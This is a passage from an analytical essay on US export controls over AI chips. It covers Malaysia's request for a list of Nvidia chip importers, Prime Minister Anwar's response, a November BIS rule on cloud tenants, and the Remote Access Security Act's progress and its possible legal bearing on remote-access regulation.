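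In December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules without knowing which companies were importing the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He asked the United States for a list of the importers so that Malaysia could track shipments and stop chips from going on to restricted destinations.

His request is reasonable, since Washington threatens countries that tolerate evasion and Malaysia cannot investigate companies it doesn't know about. But BIS may not have a complete list either. Exporters generally needed no licence for Malaysia before November, so they had no applications to file. Nvidia and the server makers know their direct customers, and BIS could ask them, as it did about Megaspeed. The new licence requirement should produce better records, but only of future shipments, and those records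 won't cover exempt American companies unless BIS shares the companies' reports. Even a complete list of importers would not show who rents the chips.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept conditions on what American companies make there, but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and producing chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as his response to the rule. However, he was talking mainly about where factories in Malaysia may sell their chips, while the rule concerns chips imported into Malaysia and the companies that use them. Malaysia could therefore allow a Chinese chip factory and still help BIS find an illegal cluster of H100s.

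Anwar did not say whether his government would help in the harder case of turning away a Chinese company that wants to rent American chips in Johor, pays on time and breaks no Malaysian law. Malaysia has told its data centres not to do business with Megaspeed and the six other newly blacklisted companies, but a short list of names is much easier to follow than a duty to trace every tenant's parent company. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that on 6 December Anwar called the restrictions worrying but under control and asked two ministers to assess their effects.

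### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working since 2024 on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS control remote access as well as the movement and use of chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that BIS could then regulate how foreign persons use controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026.

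The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists its backers as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. After the House vote, the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. A December 2026 report on the annual defence bill listed three chip-related acts that the defence bill would include, among them the Chip Security Act but not the Remote Access Security Act. BIS therefore apparently issued its rule without the power that the House had voted to give it.

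A provider that challenges the rule could use this to argue that the House would not have thought a new law necessary if BIS could already regulate a change of tenant. BIS can answer that it regulates only the chips, and that Congress may clarify a power that an agency already has. This answer is fairly strong for new shipments, since export controls have long required sellers to ask about the end use. It is weaker when a provider merely signs up a new tenant, and weaker still when an existing tenant stays.

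The Act could also cover cases that the November rule seems to leave out. Tang and Tran describe its purpose as bringing certain foreign access to computers in the United States under export controls, so it could apply to the data centre in Virginia. BIS could regulate access to hosted software without having to present a new login as a transfer. To use these powers, BIS would still have to write rules, choose thresholds and decide which customers to exclude.

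American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says an earlier version of the Act would probably make it harder for foreign adversaries to develop AI and military equipment, but could also hold back innovation in the United States. That concern applies more to the Act than to the November rule, because American cloud companies serve foreign customers from data centres at home. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expects providers to need better identity checks and records of individual transactions. They will need much of this for their foreign data centres anyway, since the November rule already requires them to investigate who owns and controls their customers.
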